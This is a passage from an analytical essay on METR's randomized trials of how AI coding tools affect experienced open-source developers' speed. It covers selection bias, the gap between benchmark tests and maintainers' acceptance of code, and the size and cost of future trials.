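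Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI, and this explanation is harder to rule out. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed less than the others, whereas one would expect them to be slowed more if extra work had caused the slowdown.

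The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. The participant who worked on the forum said he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects, where he thought AI might have helped more, because they were hard to write up as tasks for the study. The trial therefore measured uplift on a selection of his work that probably favoured the control condition, although his choices did not bias the comparison between the tasks he did submit. Another developer said after the study that he was unlikely to join a future one because he didn't want to give up AI on half his tasks. Selective submission of tasks and reluctance to take part both became much worse in the repeat trial.

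### Did developers lack practice?

A popular explanation for the slowdown was that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Before the study, 93% had used language models, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each developer a half-hour introductory call that included basic training, and occasionally sent tips during the study.

The trial offers three pieces of evidence on whether inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks that each developer did made little difference, so early struggles with the tool do not explain the result. The slowdown also did not clearly shrink as developers gained experience over their first 50 hours of use.

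For developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, the estimated time saving from AI is about zero. The original estimate was about 25%, which could have supported the practice explanation, but it came from only one developer. After the paper appeared, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, so including his tasks lowers the estimate.

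Two developers are too few to settle the question. Even a clear saving among experienced users could have another cause, because people who rely on AI for a long time may get slower at working without it. Becker and colleagues therefore listed lack of practice among the ten explanations for which the evidence is unclear. In his talk, Becker was still sceptical of this explanation but didn't rule it out.

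The jsdom maintainer had almost no experience with coding agents before the trial, so lack of practice could plausibly explain his results. He rejected that explanation, saying the agent was easy to learn and its mistakes were the real problem. In the trial he worked with one agent at a time and had to wait whenever it got stuck. He thought running several in parallel might help, because he could have reviewed one agent's code while another was stuck. Few people knew how to work with parallel agents in early 2025, and the evidence on the first 50 hours of Cursor use provides little information about that skill.

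### Passing tests and producing usable code

Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work in how a task is judged complete. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, while in an open-source project a person reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it (add it to the project). METR has compared the two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) used 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. These tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task on its own, without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its code passed all of these tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

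That is about what we would expect from the model's time horizon. With a horizon of one hour and the same steepness as in the earlier example (*k* = 1), the success curve gives 43% for a task of 1.3 hours. The horizon is based on contractors new to the code, who would have needed longer than the maintainers did, so the agent did better than this comparison implies. The tasks in the trial were therefore not unusually hard for AI, at least as measured by tests.

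METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other problems with code quality. One also contained a functional error that the maintainers' tests had missed.

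METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes each to fix the four that passed, about a third of the time needed to do such a task from scratch. The average across all 15 was 42 minutes. These estimates are rough, because the people who made them did not maintain the projects and could refer to the finished human version, which a developer at work would not have. The sample was also small, it came from projects with very strict standards, and the agent had only basic tools.

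If the estimates are taken at face value, unfinished work cannot explain the whole slowdown. If the agent's attempt takes none of the developer's time and needs 42 minutes of repair, the developer still saves 36 minutes on a 1.3-hour task. To end up 19% slower, they would have to spend another 51 minutes writing instructions, waiting, and checking the code. Developers in the trial worked alongside the AI instead of taking over its finished attempts, so the calculation is only a guide. It suggests that the time spent on supervision mattered at least as much as the time spent on repairs.

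The second comparison comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which had maintainers judge AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of them had passed its automatic tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* credits the work to Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush.

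The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing AI changes already includes this adjustment. Overall, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points), and the gap would be 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions, but rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

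The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because each model had one attempt, while people usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. In other respects the review was lenient. The maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common fault in the four test-passing changes of August 2025. The changes they reviewed were also much smaller, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier comparison.

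Correcting for a constant gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance would lower every benchmark score without changing how fast the scores rise. For uplift to fall behind benchmarks over time, the gap would have to grow. In the March data, maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which suggests that the gap did grow, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When only models that led the field at their release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The comparison is strong evidence that test scores overstated how much usable code agents produced, but only weak evidence that the overstatement was getting worse. Contamination may inflate the scores further, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as a growing problem for this benchmark.

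Even code that is usually right may save little time if the developer cannot tell when it is wrong. Becker suggests that developers might need output to be correct 95–99% of the time before they could accept it without much checking. He offers this as a possible explanation, and the trial did not measure such a threshold. If he is right, a benchmark score could rise from 40% to 80% while developers still read every line.

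### What the result says about later tools

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and most of its tasks were finished before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May. Becker and colleagues warned that near-future models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. They thought their results were compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they did not claim that AI slowed down most developers at the time. A quarter of the developers in the trial appeared to be faster with AI, though the estimates for individuals are very uncertain. The estimate for the participant who worked on the forum ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up.

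One participant in the trial was struck by how much the models had improved between February, when he took part, and July, when the paper was published. He thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. By February 2026, METR thought developers were likely getting more from AI than a year earlier, but it called the data from its repeat trial "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

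Newer models could address some of the supported explanations for the slowdown. More reliable output would reduce the time developers spend on checking and repair, and agents that search a whole project before editing could pick up more of its unwritten rules. But the developers would still know their code well, and someone who already knows the answer saves only the time it takes to write it down. Developers like these should therefore gain less from a given improvement in AI than people working in unfamiliar code.

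## Did the repeat trial with newer tools show uplift rising?

METR's repeat trial gave better results for AI than its early 2025 trial, which suggests that uplift rose. It doesn't show by how much, because the estimates are imprecise and the tools were not the only thing that changed between the trials.

METR (2026) began the repeat trial in August 2025 and described it the following February. The data came from 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of the rate in the first trial, but kept the basic method the same. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

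| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84x |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

METR reports the repeat results as changes in completion time of −18% and −4%, where a negative number means developers were faster with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown.

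*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to claims that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and METR considers the data unreliable.

Combining the two groups' estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 6% less time with AI, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone don't support a claim that strong, but METR also relies on conversations with participants and on the likely direction of the bias. Even with a downward bias, the true saving could be smaller than the 18% estimate, because chance could have raised that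 estimate by more than the bias lowered it.

Two other problems could have moved the estimates in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting all the time until the agent finished would understate the time saved, while counting only the minutes spent on the task would leave out time lost in switching. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, such as in how many tests they wrote. Measured uplift would be too low if they wrote more tests with AI and too high if they wrote fewer. METR judged both problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

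### What changed between the trials

None of the available comparisons is a clean test of newer tools, because none changes only the tools. In the table below, the gain in speed is one group's time ratio divided by the other's. I calculated these gains from METR's published estimates; METR did not report them itself.

| Comparison | Tools | Developers | Projects | Pay | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
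| First trial to returning developers | newer | 10 of the original 16 | probably similar | $150 to $50 | 1.45x (1.05x to 2.00x) |
| First trial to new developers | newer | different | more varied | $150 to $50 | 1.24x (1.02x to 1.51x) |
| New to returning developers, within the repeat | same period | different | different | same | 1.17x (0.86x to 1.59x) |

The returning developers offer the best comparison, but it is imperfect because the starting figure of 1.19 comes from all 16 original participants. Neither the first trial's paper nor METR's account of the repeat gives a separate early-2025 result for the ten who returned. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer in the first trial but labelled developers only by how many tasks they had done. The public dataset, which Reinhart (2025) used for a statistics exercise in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, also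 identifies them by number.

This gap matters because developers varied widely. If AI had made no difference on average to those ten in early 2025, their gain would be 1.22x instead of 1.45x, and if it had slowed them by 40%, the gain would be 1.71x. Four of the original 16 appeared to be faster with AI, and nobody outside METR can easily tell how many of those four returned.

The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. Becker and colleagues had thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects, which suggests this group should have saved more. Its estimated saving was smaller than the other group's, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The result doesn't support the idea that AI helps more on such projects, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence against it.

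The lower pay applied to tasks done with and without AI, so it shouldn't directly bias the comparison, but it could change who took part and which tasks they submitted. Developers who expect a task to take far longer without AI have less reason to submit it, and risk being assigned to do it that way, at $50 an hour than at $150. METR thinks the pay cut probably added to the selection effects, but attributes them mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI.

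### The gain in speed and the growth in the horizon

The horizon's rise from 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) amounts to 2.4 doublings. Spread over these, the returning developers' 1.45x gain in speed comes to:

1.45^(1/2.4) = 1.17 per doubling

To get a rough interval, one can work with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, their widths imply a standard error of 0.079 for the first trial and 0.144 for the returning developers. The logarithm of 1.45 is 0.372, so the calculation is:

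standard error of the gain = √(0.079² + 0.144²) = 0.164

95% interval = exp(0.372 ± 1.96 × 0.164) = 1.05x to 2.00x

Per doubling of the horizon, the interval runs from 1.02x to 1.33x.

This calculation treats the two trials as independent, although ten people took part in both. If the same developers tend to benefit most from AI each time, the errors partly cancel and the interval should be somewhat narrower. The calculation also assumes that the ten were typical of the original 16. It doesn't account for lower pay, missing tasks or errors in recorded time, so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

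The horizon figures only roughly match the tools developers used. Opus 4.5 came out in November, about three months after the repeat began. Using GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes instead gives 1.8 doublings and a gain of 1.22x per doubling. In the first trial, developers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on nearly a quarter of the AI-allowed tasks in the labelled recordings, so the starting horizon may have been shorter than an hour.

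Proportional growth would require a gain of 5.3x, far outside the interval, and selection effects are unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose the returning developers withheld half their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and that AI could do all of it instantly. Their overall time ratio would then be 0.41, and the gain since early 2025 would be only 2.9x. This calculation leaves out developers who refused to take part, who may have gained more.

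The repeat trial provides much less evidence about slower growth, and its interval is too wide to distinguish between very different rates. Kwa's estimate from his game, 31% per doubling, is just inside the interval. So is a gain of 3% per doubling, about the rate in Merali's trial with consultants and other professionals. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2x, three doublings would raise it to 1.3x at the lower rate and 2.7x at the higher one.

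### Variation between developers, tasks and trials

Some people could have saved much more than the 6% average. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for such differences in the data METR released. TFD's estimate for the whole sample was also 6%.

TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The first trial had a similar pattern, with no slowdown on the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and favoured one that gave a large difference. Also, only fairly long tasks can save an hour, so the split partly compares long tasks with short ones. TFD did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

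To compare developers, TFD used a model that lets the effect of AI vary between them and pulls extreme individual results towards the average. The developer who benefited most had an estimated time saving of 25%, or a speed-up of 1.33x. Some developers report much higher speed-ups. Either those developers were overestimating their gains, or the people and tasks with the largest gains were missing from the data.

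TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with the largest savings in the sample, and that the missing developers resembled the developer with the largest saving. This raises the overall saving from 6% to about 20%, a speed-up of 1.25x. These assumptions deliberately favour a large saving, but the result is not an upper limit, because developers who refused to work without AI might benefit far more than anyone who agreed to.

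Trial results can also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. A separate reanalysis of METR's first trial estimated how much results might vary across repeated trials even if the tools stayed the same. It treated a trial's result as the sum of an average effect, a shift specific to that trial, and random error. The size of such shifts can't be estimated from one trial, so the reanalysis used their typical size in collections of randomized trials in medicine and economics.

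The narrowest version of the model based on the medical trials predicts that a new trial would find anything from 50% less time with AI to 143% more. A comparable version based on the economic trials predicts anything from 2.4 times faster to 2.8 times slower. An 18% saving is well within both ranges. Across versions of the model, the probability that the average effect in early 2025 was a slowdown was between 66% and 79%, so even the direction of the original result was less certain than its confidence interval implied.

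These ranges are probably too wide for METR's repeat, because they allow for trials with different participants and methods, whereas METR used much the same method and some of the same people. But fairly small shifts would still undermine the comparison. If differences in factors such as pay and task choice typically moved each trial's result by 7%, the interval for the returning developers' gain would just reach 1x, or no change. If they moved it by about 20%, which is typical of the medical trials in that model, the interval would run from about 0.8x to 2.7x.

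### Can other teams' trials extend the series?

Two trials make a very short series, so the table adds earlier experiments from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) to METR's results. *Echoes of AI* reviewed several experiments with older tools and reported one that its own team ran in late 2024. For METR's repeat trial, the table uses the combined estimate.

| Trial | AI tools | Work | Change in time | Speed-up |
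|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, published 2023 | GitHub Copilot | a simple web server | 56% less | 2.3x |
| ANZ Bank, published 2024 | GitHub Copilot | short algorithm exercises | 42% less | 1.7x |
| Google, 2024 | code completion, chat and an automatic paste tool | one C++ task | 21% less | 1.3x |
| Borg and colleagues, late 2024 | AI assistants before the spread of coding agents | a new feature in a web application | 31% less (median) | 1.4x |
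| METR, early 2025 | mostly Cursor with Claude | developers' own tasks | 19% more | 0.84x |
| METR, late 2025 | newer tools, including coding agents | developers' own tasks | 6% less | 1.07x |

These results probably differ because the trials measured different things, from a small new program at GitHub to large, familiar projects at METR. Treating them as one series would mean that uplift fell by almost two thirds between 2023 and early 2025 while models improved on every major coding benchmark, which is much less likely.

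It is also unclear what "56% faster" means. The table treats it as 56% less time, but it could also mean 1.56 times the speed, which is 36% less time. In another experiment that Borg and colleagues describe, 24 participants met 65% more of their programming task's requirements per minute with AI. Becker and colleagues list this result as "65% faster", next to GitHub's 56%, but it converts to only 39% less time.

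Adjusting for differences between participants would be hard too. At ANZ Bank, people who were less proficient in Python gained most from AI, while at Google, senior developers gained more than junior ones. A correction for experience based on one of these trials would make the other's estimate less accurate. The overall time saving at Google was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

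How people use AI also matters. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, the median saving was 31%, but the estimate for habitual AI users was 56%. The habitual-user estimate was observational, so those users may also have differed in other ways. If the figures are right, measured uplift could rise because more participants had become regular users, even without better models.

Becker and colleagues compared their first trial with six earlier studies. Three measured performance on artificial tasks. The other three studied real work but counted output, and found increases of 26%, 37% and 55%. None of the six timed experienced developers on real tasks chosen in advance. Five used models weaker than GPT-4, and the Google researchers who ran the sixth did not report which models they used. The older trials therefore show what AI could do at the time for particular kinds of work, but their results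 can't serve as earlier data points in METR's series.

Measuring a trend requires applying one method to several generations of tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this for autocomplete, interactive coding agents and autonomous agents, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. This avoids combining unrelated trials, but it relies on matching similar developers instead of assigning AI at random.

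### The size, timing and cost of further trials

Suppose METR wanted to detect a 1.2x gain in speed between two new trials of equal size. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, which requires the change to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the times were as variable as in the first trial, which had 246 tasks, the number needed would be:

tasks per trial = 246 × (2.8 × √2 × 0.079 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 720

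Both trials together would need about 1,450 tasks. The repeat trial already had more than 800, but its estimates were less precise than expected from that many tasks. With the first trial's variability, about 460 tasks would have been enough to produce the combined interval. Recorded times may have varied more in the repeat, or METR may have calculated the intervals more cautiously. At the repeat's precision, each new trial would need about 1,270 tasks.

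Giving each developer more tasks would help only up to a point, since AI helps some developers more than others. At the first trial's average of 15 tasks each, 720 tasks would take about 47 developers. METR recruited its original 16 from 51 people who had filled in an interest survey, first narrowing them down to about 20. At that rate, each trial would need about 150 volunteers.

Trials also take long enough for the tools to change during them. If the horizon doubles every four months and each doubling multiplies speed-up by 1.17, speed-up takes just under five months to rise by a factor of 1.2. The first trial took about five months, and METR published results from the repeat six months after starting it. During a six-month trial, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold. The result would average over tools of quite different ability, and if developers spread their tasks evenly, the typical task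 would be three months old when the trial ended.

Dividing a trial into months doesn't solve this, because each month has too few tasks. When Becker and colleagues divided the first trial this way, the intervals for two months extended to about 1,800% more time with AI.

A change in uplift is easier to detect when the trials are further apart. Over a year, three doublings at 1.17x each would give a gain of 1.6x. Two trials could detect that gain with about 110 tasks each, or about 190 each if their precision matched the repeat trial's. Yearly trials could therefore show whether uplift was rising at roughly the rate METR's two trials suggest, provided participants, pay and projects stayed similar.

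Finding out whether the growth was speeding up would take at least three trials, to compare the gain from the first to the second with the gain from the second to the third. The middle trial's result is used in both gains, so its error counts double. If the trials were equally spaced, detecting a 1.2x difference between the two gains would take three times as many tasks per trial, or about 2,200.

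The cost depends mostly on developers' pay. If tasks take two hours on average, as they did in the first trial, 720 tasks would cost $216,000 at $150 an hour or $72,000 at $50. The larger trial of 1,270 tasks, based on the repeat's precision, would cost $381,000 or $127,000. These sums exclude METR's staff and the time developers spend on calls, surveys and preparing their task lists, which took each developer up to five hours in the first trial.

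On the same assumption, the repeat's 800 tasks cost about $80,000, compared with $74,000 for the first trial's 246. By paying a lower rate, METR got more than three times as much data for about the same money, but it also gave developers less reason to accept tasks without AI. METR has since suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to get more developers to comply.

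## What happens to the estimate when experts will not work without AI?

Even a very large trial would miss a rise in uplift if it left out the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. METR had this problem in its repeat trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Refusals probably make the measured uplift too small. They can also hide its growth, because developers have more reason to refuse as the tools improve.

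### How the control condition failed

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the trial and get finished. In the repeat trial, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks before assignment. Others left control tasks unfinished or could not say how long their AI-assisted tasks had taken.

Recruiting and keeping developers became harder because more of them refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the first trial, invited back for the repeat, wanted to help but added, "I really like using AI!" Such refusals bias the estimate for experienced open-source developers in general, though not for the developers who stayed. They probably make the time saving look too small, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. But people can like AI without being faster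 with it. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down. If developers refused mainly because they find unaided work tedious, they might gain little more from AI than those who took part.

The bias from withheld tasks is more certain, because participants described it themselves. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, saying "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". The comparison between submitted tasks remains fair, but it probably understates the time AI saves across all of these developers' work. The size of the understatement is unknown, because METR gives no count of the withheld tasks and says only that selection seemed to affect a minority of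 developers and of tasks.

Unfinished tasks bias the comparison because they make the two groups of tasks differ after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished no control tasks. Suppose a developer has ten control tasks that all look like two hours' work, but two of them turn out to take six hours. The geometric mean is 2.5 hours, but it falls to two hours if the developer abandons the two long tasks. With AI, the developer finishes ten similar tasks, each in 20% less time, which also gives a geometric mean of two hours, so the trial would find no effect despite the time saved.

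METR's method adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, so it can correct for tasks that looked long from the start but not for tasks that proved unexpectedly hard. If developers give up on those, the bias again makes the saving look too small. For the developer who finished no control tasks, the bias could run in either direction, because there is no unaided work by the same person for comparison. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that the tasks developers had deliberately dropped looked much like the rest. METR reports no such check for the repeat, though it ranks unfinished tasks among the less severe problems.

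Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Suppose agents work on three tasks during the same two hours, and each task would take an hour and a half by hand. A developer could honestly record two hours for each task, which gives a time ratio of 1.33 (a 33% slowdown), or divide the two hours among the tasks, which gives 0.44 (a 56% saving). The error mostly affects AI-allowed tasks, so it doesn't cancel out between the conditions.

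### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that refusals and withheld tasks together make its estimate a likely lower bound on the true saving. The argument depends on developers having withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and on those expectations being right.

In early 2025, developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, so they overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.57. If developers in the repeat study were equally over-optimistic, a task they expected to finish 1.57 times faster with AI would take just as long as without it, while one they expected to finish ten times faster would still be more than six times faster. AI would therefore still save a lot of time on tasks like the 20-hour ones that the developer avoided.

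The direction of the bias depends more on whether developers can tell which tasks gain most. Both trials suggest that they can to some extent, which supports METR's argument, but the differences were small. In the repeat, AI saved 12% on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour. If developers had withheld half of all their tasks and AI saved 12% on those too, the true saving would be 9% instead of the 6% measured. A much larger bias would require the withheld tasks to gain far more than the most promising ones that developers submitted. That is plausible, since some developers couldn't bear the thought of doing them by hand, but the trial has no data on the withheld tasks.

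The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. Consider a developer who values their time at $100 an hour and has a task that takes 20 hours without AI. Doing it in the control condition leaves them $1,000 better off if they are paid $150 an hour, but $1,000 worse off at $50 an hour. Lower pay could therefore make developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, even if the tools had not changed. The measured saving would still be too small, but the increase in refusals would be poor evidence that uplift had risen. METR, however, thinks pay mattered less than rising expectations of AI.

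Differences in quality could bias the estimate either way, but they seem to have been small with older tools. Becker and colleagues found similar code quality in both conditions of the first trial, and little difference in the time developers spent on changes after review. In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who took over other people's code found it no easier or harder to work with if it had been written with AI assistants. But newer agents can write tests and documentation with little effort from the developer, so the differences may have grown since.

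Lost practice is the clearest reason the true saving could be smaller than the estimate. If developers become slower at working without AI, the control tasks take longer and AI appears to save more time, even though nobody works faster with it. For this to explain the whole 18% saving among returning developers, their unaided work would have to take 22% longer than before. That seems unlikely within a year for experienced developers. But the 6% saving estimated for all participants would require unaided work to take only about 6% longer. There is little evidence either way. One participant compared unaided work to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests impatience as much as lost skill.

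Growing dependence on AI counts as higher uplift, even if the developer gets no more done than two years ago. A long series of trials could therefore show rising uplift partly because developers were getting worse at working without AI.

METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, since lost practice would have to be substantial to outweigh the missing tasks. But its estimate is not a strict lower bound, which would have to hold whatever the missing tasks were like.

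### How withheld tasks can flatten a trend

METR expects selection to become "more dramatic" as AI improves and developers' expectations rise. Selection would cancel out when comparing two trials only if it reduced the measured speed-up by the same factor in both. An invented example shows how a growing selection effect could hide most of the growth in uplift.

Suppose developers have ordinary tasks, where AI barely helps (a time ratio of 0.95), and AI-suited tasks, where it helps a lot. In year one, 40% of tasks are AI-suited, with a time ratio of 0.4, and developers withhold three quarters of them. By year two, better tools have raised the AI-suited share to 60% and cut the time ratio on those tasks to 0.25, and developers withhold nine tenths of them.

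Using geometric means, the true time ratio in year one is:

0.95^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 = 0.67, a saving of 33%

Out of every 100 tasks, the trial receives all 60 ordinary ones but only 10 of the 40 AI-suited ones. The measured time ratio is therefore:

0.95^(60/70) × 0.4^(10/70) = 0.84, a saving of 16%

In year two, developers submit 40 ordinary tasks and 6 AI-suited ones to the trial. The table shows the results and what they would be if developers withheld a different share of the AI-suited tasks that year.

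| Tasks included | Time saved, year one | Time saved, year two | Growth in speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 33% | 57% | 1.58x |
| Trial, nine tenths withheld in year two | 16% | 20% | 1.05x |
| Trial, three quarters withheld in both years | 16% | 34% | 1.27x |
| Trial, 19 in 20 withheld in year two | 16% | 13% | 0.97x |

If the share withheld stays constant, the estimate understates the growth in uplift but still rises clearly. Most of the flattening comes from an increase in that share, and a slightly larger increase would make uplift appear to fall in a year when the true speed-up grew by more than half.

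A larger sample would not solve this. With the variability of METR's first trial, about 120 tasks per trial would be enough to detect the true growth if developers submitted all their tasks. Detecting the 1.05x would take about 9,400 tasks per trial, and the estimate would still be wrong.

Developers in the example withhold 30% of their tasks in year one and 54% in year two. METR had the impression that selection affected a minority of tasks in its repeat trial, which would make that trial closer to year one. Because selection was stronger in the repeat than in the first trial, the 1.45x gain between them may be too low. A lack of growth in later trials of this kind would be weak evidence that uplift had stopped rising. A clear increase would be stronger evidence that uplift was rising, unless higher pay had brought the missing tasks back in at the same time.

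### What bounds on the missing tasks could recover

Researchers can calculate how far the missing tasks could change a result by making favourable and unfavourable assumptions about them. If developers withhold a share *w* of their tasks:

true time ratio = (ratio on submitted tasks)^(1 − *w*) × (ratio on withheld tasks)^*w*

The next table applies this formula to the 6% saving for all participants in the repeat trial. The second column assumes that AI slows the withheld tasks by 19%, as in the first trial. The last column assumes a time ratio of 0.1, as for the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks.

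| Share of tasks withheld | If AI slows them by 19% | If AI halves their time | If AI cuts their time to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% less time | 12% less | 25% less |
| 20% | 1% less time | 17% less | 40% less |
| 40% | 3% more time | 27% less | 62% less |

These ranges don't account for developers who refused to take part or for uncertainty in the 6%, but they show why it is useful to count the withheld tasks. If 10% of tasks were withheld, the true saving is between 4% and 25% under these assumptions, but we learn very little from the trial if the share was 40%.

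To count the tasks that developers withhold, a trial would need a list of everything each developer planned to do, written before tasks are randomly assigned. Developers would give a reason for withholding each task, since some are left out for reasons other than reluctance to work without AI, such as being hard to write up. They would also give forecasts with and without AI for these tasks, as they already do for submitted ones. Because open-source work leaves a public record, researchers could check the lists against changes that developers made outside the trial.

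To account for refusals, the trial would need to record how many people it invited, how much they already used AI, why some declined, and what pay would have changed their minds. METR has better information than any questionnaire could provide on the six of the first trial's 16 developers who did not take part in the repeat. It could compare their early-2025 results with those of the ten who did. The individual estimates are noisy, but a large difference between the two groups would suggest how refusals changed the sample.

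Unfinished tasks are easier to handle if developers record the hours they spent before stopping. A task that someone abandons after five hours would have taken at least five, and standard statistical methods can use that lower bound instead of discarding the task.

The most useful addition would be real data on some of the withheld tasks. Researchers could pick 50 at random, offer much higher pay for them, and assign half to be done with AI and half without. If working times varied as much as in the first trial, 50 tasks would easily distinguish a halved working time from a 19% slowdown. If each task took two hours with AI and 20 without, paying developers $300 an hour would cost $165,000, about twice the estimated total for the whole repeat trial. Some developers would still refuse, but the bounds would then need to cover only their tasks.

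### Remedies that keep a no-AI condition

METR now calls its original method "unreliable" and has listed several ways to change the trial while keeping the control condition. Each change fixes some selection effects but makes other problems worse.

Higher pay should reduce both refusals and withholding, and METR suggests combining it with shorter, more intensive trials. If each task took two hours, a developer could do 15 in a week, so 48 developers could complete the 720 tasks needed to detect a 1.2x gain between two trials. The tools would hardly change during that week. But developers in a short trial could easily postpone AI-suited tasks until the following week, so they might withhold as much as in a long trial unless they had to submit all their work. A short trial would also measure developers in their first days back at unaided work, when lost practice probably matters most.

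Raising pay also makes a new trial harder to compare with older ones, because part of any increase in uplift could come from tasks that developers would previously have withheld. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly varying pay within one trial, for example by offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150. If the measured saving were 6% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one, the difference would directly indicate how much selection had reduced the lower estimate. The original pay cut can't be used this way because the tools changed at the same time.

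Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from withholding tasks. It also lets researchers judge quality by one standard and record time for one task at a time. But a fixed task is less realistic. Few people will know the code in a task written by someone else, so it would probably show more uplift than developers get in their own projects. The task also has to be new to each participant, so researchers must compare different people instead of different tasks done by the same person. People can still refuse to join, or quit when they learn that they have to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids this last problem by comparing two AI models, with no unaided group.

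METR's other option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have much less reason to withhold particular tasks, since tasks would no longer be randomly assigned one by one. But developers who won't do half their work without AI are even less likely to risk doing all of it without AI, and those assigned to the control group may drop out.

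Randomizing people is also less precise. With *m* tasks per developer, and a share *ρ* of the variation in task times due to differences between developers, the number of tasks must rise by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If *ρ* is 0.1, a plausible but invented figure, and each developer does 15 tasks, the factor is 2.4. The trial would have to grow from 720 tasks and 48 developers to about 1,730 tasks and 115 developers.

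This design's advantage over the others is that developers know they will have AI for a month, so they can plan their work around it and take on projects they would never have started otherwise. Researchers could then measure value uplift, but they would have to judge what all the work was worth, because the two groups would no longer be doing similar tasks.
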